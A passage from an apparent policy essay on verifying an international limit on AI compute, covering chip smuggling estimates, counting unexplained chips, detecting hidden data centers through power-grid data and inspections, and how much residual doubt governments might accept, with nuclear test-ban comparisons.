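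The usual answer, from game theory, is that both governments may fear AI and still want to be slightly ahead of the other. If they fear it more, they may agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. This is a good reason not to rely on fear alone, but it doesn't address the critic's 70 percent.

The same critic believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage, so if the critic is right, most of them would fail before then. A state cut off from new chips would have to run its stock in shifts or keep a large reserve, and either would slow the work further. But the five-year figure is the critic's impression, and chips may last longer if they are run gently.

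Another critic worries that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is already too much. By one rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, that hardware could run more than a million minds. The scenario's defenders answer that the declared projects would have far more compute and stay ahead. That depends on whether the agreement lets those projects keep their compute. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be a tiny share of 200 million H100-equivalents, but it could be the most powerful AI system in the world if states had dismantled the rest.

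### Counting the chips that already exist

The supplement's estimate assumes that the United States can tell roughly how many chips China should have. In principle, that is simple bookkeeping:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips worn out or destroyed.

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, so an error of only 1 percent would be about 200,000 chips. It could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, though knowing the owner does not show which building the chips are in. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

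Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. At the upper end of the interval, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

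Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much compute was smuggled into China. The first added up indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and its median was about 700,000.

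That agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about unseen trade. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators noticed between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the export-side estimate by a factor of eight. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The newer estimates draw on the older ones, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than three independent studies would provide.

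A single company can account for much of the uncertainty. The Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI also considers it possible that none did.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal in China, and many probably run in ordinary commercial data centers that Beijing could declare on the first day of an agreement. But outsiders could not check the declaration. If China declared 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents when it had 1.6 million, its figure would still fall within Epoch AI's interval. The undeclared 1.3 million would fill 13 reference facilities.

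The smuggling estimate also makes the AI Futures team's range look too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already moved about 3 percent of world compute, twice the upper end of what the team thinks China could secretly divert. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the smugglers faced patchy enforcement and the team assumes competent enforcement. But an agreement signed soon would have to rely on existing records.

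Records could improve quickly for new chips. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips, so inspectors could count the output at those plants. Governments would have to trace older chips after the fact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests using distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who know how data centers are built. The uncertainty would be greatest when the agreement starts, because the older chips would matter less each year as they wore out.

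### Grid data, inspections and insiders

Chip records might show that 100,000 chips are missing, and satellite images might show several thousand buildings that could hold them. Inspectors need other evidence to work out which buildings do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, with satellite images only as a supplement. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

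The technical layers mostly cover chips that inspectors already know about. They make declared chips harder to misuse, so a cheating state has to rely on undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors depend more on people, through whistleblower programs and interviews. These methods could start with little preparation, while the technical layers still need years of research. How well whistleblowing and interviews work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise separates the search for covert projects from the monitoring of declared chips and organisations.

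Power data could be a strong addition if inspectors can trust it. A cluster of 16 H100 chips uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. A cluster on its own meter would stand out because it runs day and night, while most businesses close at night. Parshall studied 796 buildings that each averaged more than 50 kilowatts and found only six where average power was usually above 90 percent of peak power.

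The Canadian utility BC Hydro has shown that looking for missing power can work on a large scale. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 97 megawatts, or almost two thirds of what the reference facility needs. Parshall estimates that the stolen power went to some 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. Using about 9,000 devices and a method much like that of Malaysia's utility, BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

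A careful operator would hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the hidden power use must stay below a fifth of the host's total to escape notice. Under that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, but only about fifty could hide 20,000 chips, which would use 32 megawatts. Those fifty are refineries, steel mills, chip factories and similar plants, and inspectors could visit all of them.

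For smaller clusters, Parshall calculates how many random visits would find at least one. If every visit to a guilty site succeeds, then for a 95 percent chance

visits needed ≈ possible hosts × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ hidden sites)).

With 131 clusters of 16 chips spread among 235,000 hosts, inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A smaller project can be harder to catch, because thirteen such clusters, enough for a training run a tenth as large, would require about 24,000 visits a year.

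Fewer sites can hide a larger hall. Interpolating between Parshall's figures gives perhaps 3,000 American sites that could each hide a one-megawatt hall. If the reference facility were spread over 150 of them, one site in twenty would contain part of it, and about 60 random visits to the 3,000 sites would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden hall.

These results assume that the grid data is accurate. A state with a covert project could alter the utility's records, build a power supply off the grid or let a hall use much more than a fifth of its host's electricity. If that made the pool of possible hosts ten times as large, inspectors would need to make ten times as many visits. They could install their own meters at substations, and the state would then have to explain any metered power that did not appear on a customer's bill.

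### What a clean search is worth

Suppose that before a search, analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a hidden site. The search would find such a site 80 percent of the time, and inspectors resolve every false alarm. If they find nothing, then

remaining chance = (0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 5 percent.

Of 100 such countries, 20 would have a hidden site. The search would detect 16 of them and find nothing in the other 84 countries, including the four whose hidden sites it missed.

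The answer depends on both starting figures.

| Chance that the search finds a hidden site | Remaining chance, from 20 percent | Remaining chance, from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 80 percent | 5 percent | 17 percent |
| 50 percent | 11 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 47 percent |

The last row matters most for small sites. Satellite images that would reveal 80% of reference facilities might reveal only 10% of small halls. Finding nothing would then be good evidence that there is no large site, but would barely help rule out a small hall. Governments should therefore check what size of site a search could have found before they are reassured by an empty result.

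A second search that also finds 80 percent of hidden sites would reduce the remaining chance from 5 percent to 1 percent, but only if it misses sites for different reasons than the first. More pictures of Tarmiya would not have helped analysts who did not know what an Iraqi separator plant looked like. If the first search missed a data center because it looked like a steel mill, a second team with the same images would probably miss it too. Grid data or a technician's testimony would be a more useful second test.

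Rivals will also disagree about how likely cheating was before the search began. A government that starts at 50 percent will still see a one-in-six chance of cheating after a search finds nothing, while the same search leaves a government with a lower starting estimate at 5 percent. Chip records can narrow this gap. Both governments have reason to start lower if nearly every chip is accounted for, and both should start higher if 300,000 are missing.

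### How much doubt governments might accept

No calculation can settle whether 5 percent is low enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from the science. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that most needed inspectors.

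If the 150 one-megawatt halls were hidden among 3,000 possible hosts, random visits over two years would have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one at three visits a year, 51 percent at seven, and 84 percent at 18, the annual number under the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty. Good leads would raise these chances. An agreement on AI could therefore get useful assurance from a number of inspections that governments have accepted before, provided that grid data had already narrowed the list of possible hosts.

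*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites IAEA assessments of about a 90 percent chance of detecting covert nuclear weapons work. In the example with a 20 percent starting chance, that detection rate would leave about 2 percent. The 90 percent figure is a natural benchmark, but it may be too high, since the first leads to Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar came from intelligence agencies and an opposition group rather than the IAEA.

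Daley warns that demands for certainty can escalate. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. In the debate over nuclear tests, opponents could point to a real method of cheating, muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity, and assume that it would go perfectly. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue the same way about a data center in a mine.

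Daley points out that an agreement gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run after someone has already copied the finished model. The reference facility could pass California's reporting threshold in 29 days, so a search that needs two years to reach 95 percent certainty may be too slow to catch one large run. Such a search is better suited to finding a project that needs its chips for many years, like the one in *AI 2040*.

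The acceptable level of doubt also depends on what the cheater expects. Parshall uses a simple rule from the theory of inspections, under which a rational state cheats only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught are equally large, a 50 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a state. If the state thinks a secret lead in AI is worth nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90 percent. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept almost any risk, in which case better searches alone would not stop it. Deterrence depends on how likely the cheater thinks discovery is, so it helps for verifiers to demonstrate what they can find, though this may also teach the cheater what to avoid.

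Discovery must also lead to a penalty. Evidence that chips are missing may be enough for sanctions, but an inspection or an attack requires a location. Teague and colleagues note that even without an agreement, deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's compute. The critic who expects other states to bomb a covert project assumes that they will know where it is. If records showed that 100,000 chips were missing, those states would know that something was wrong, but not where the chips were.
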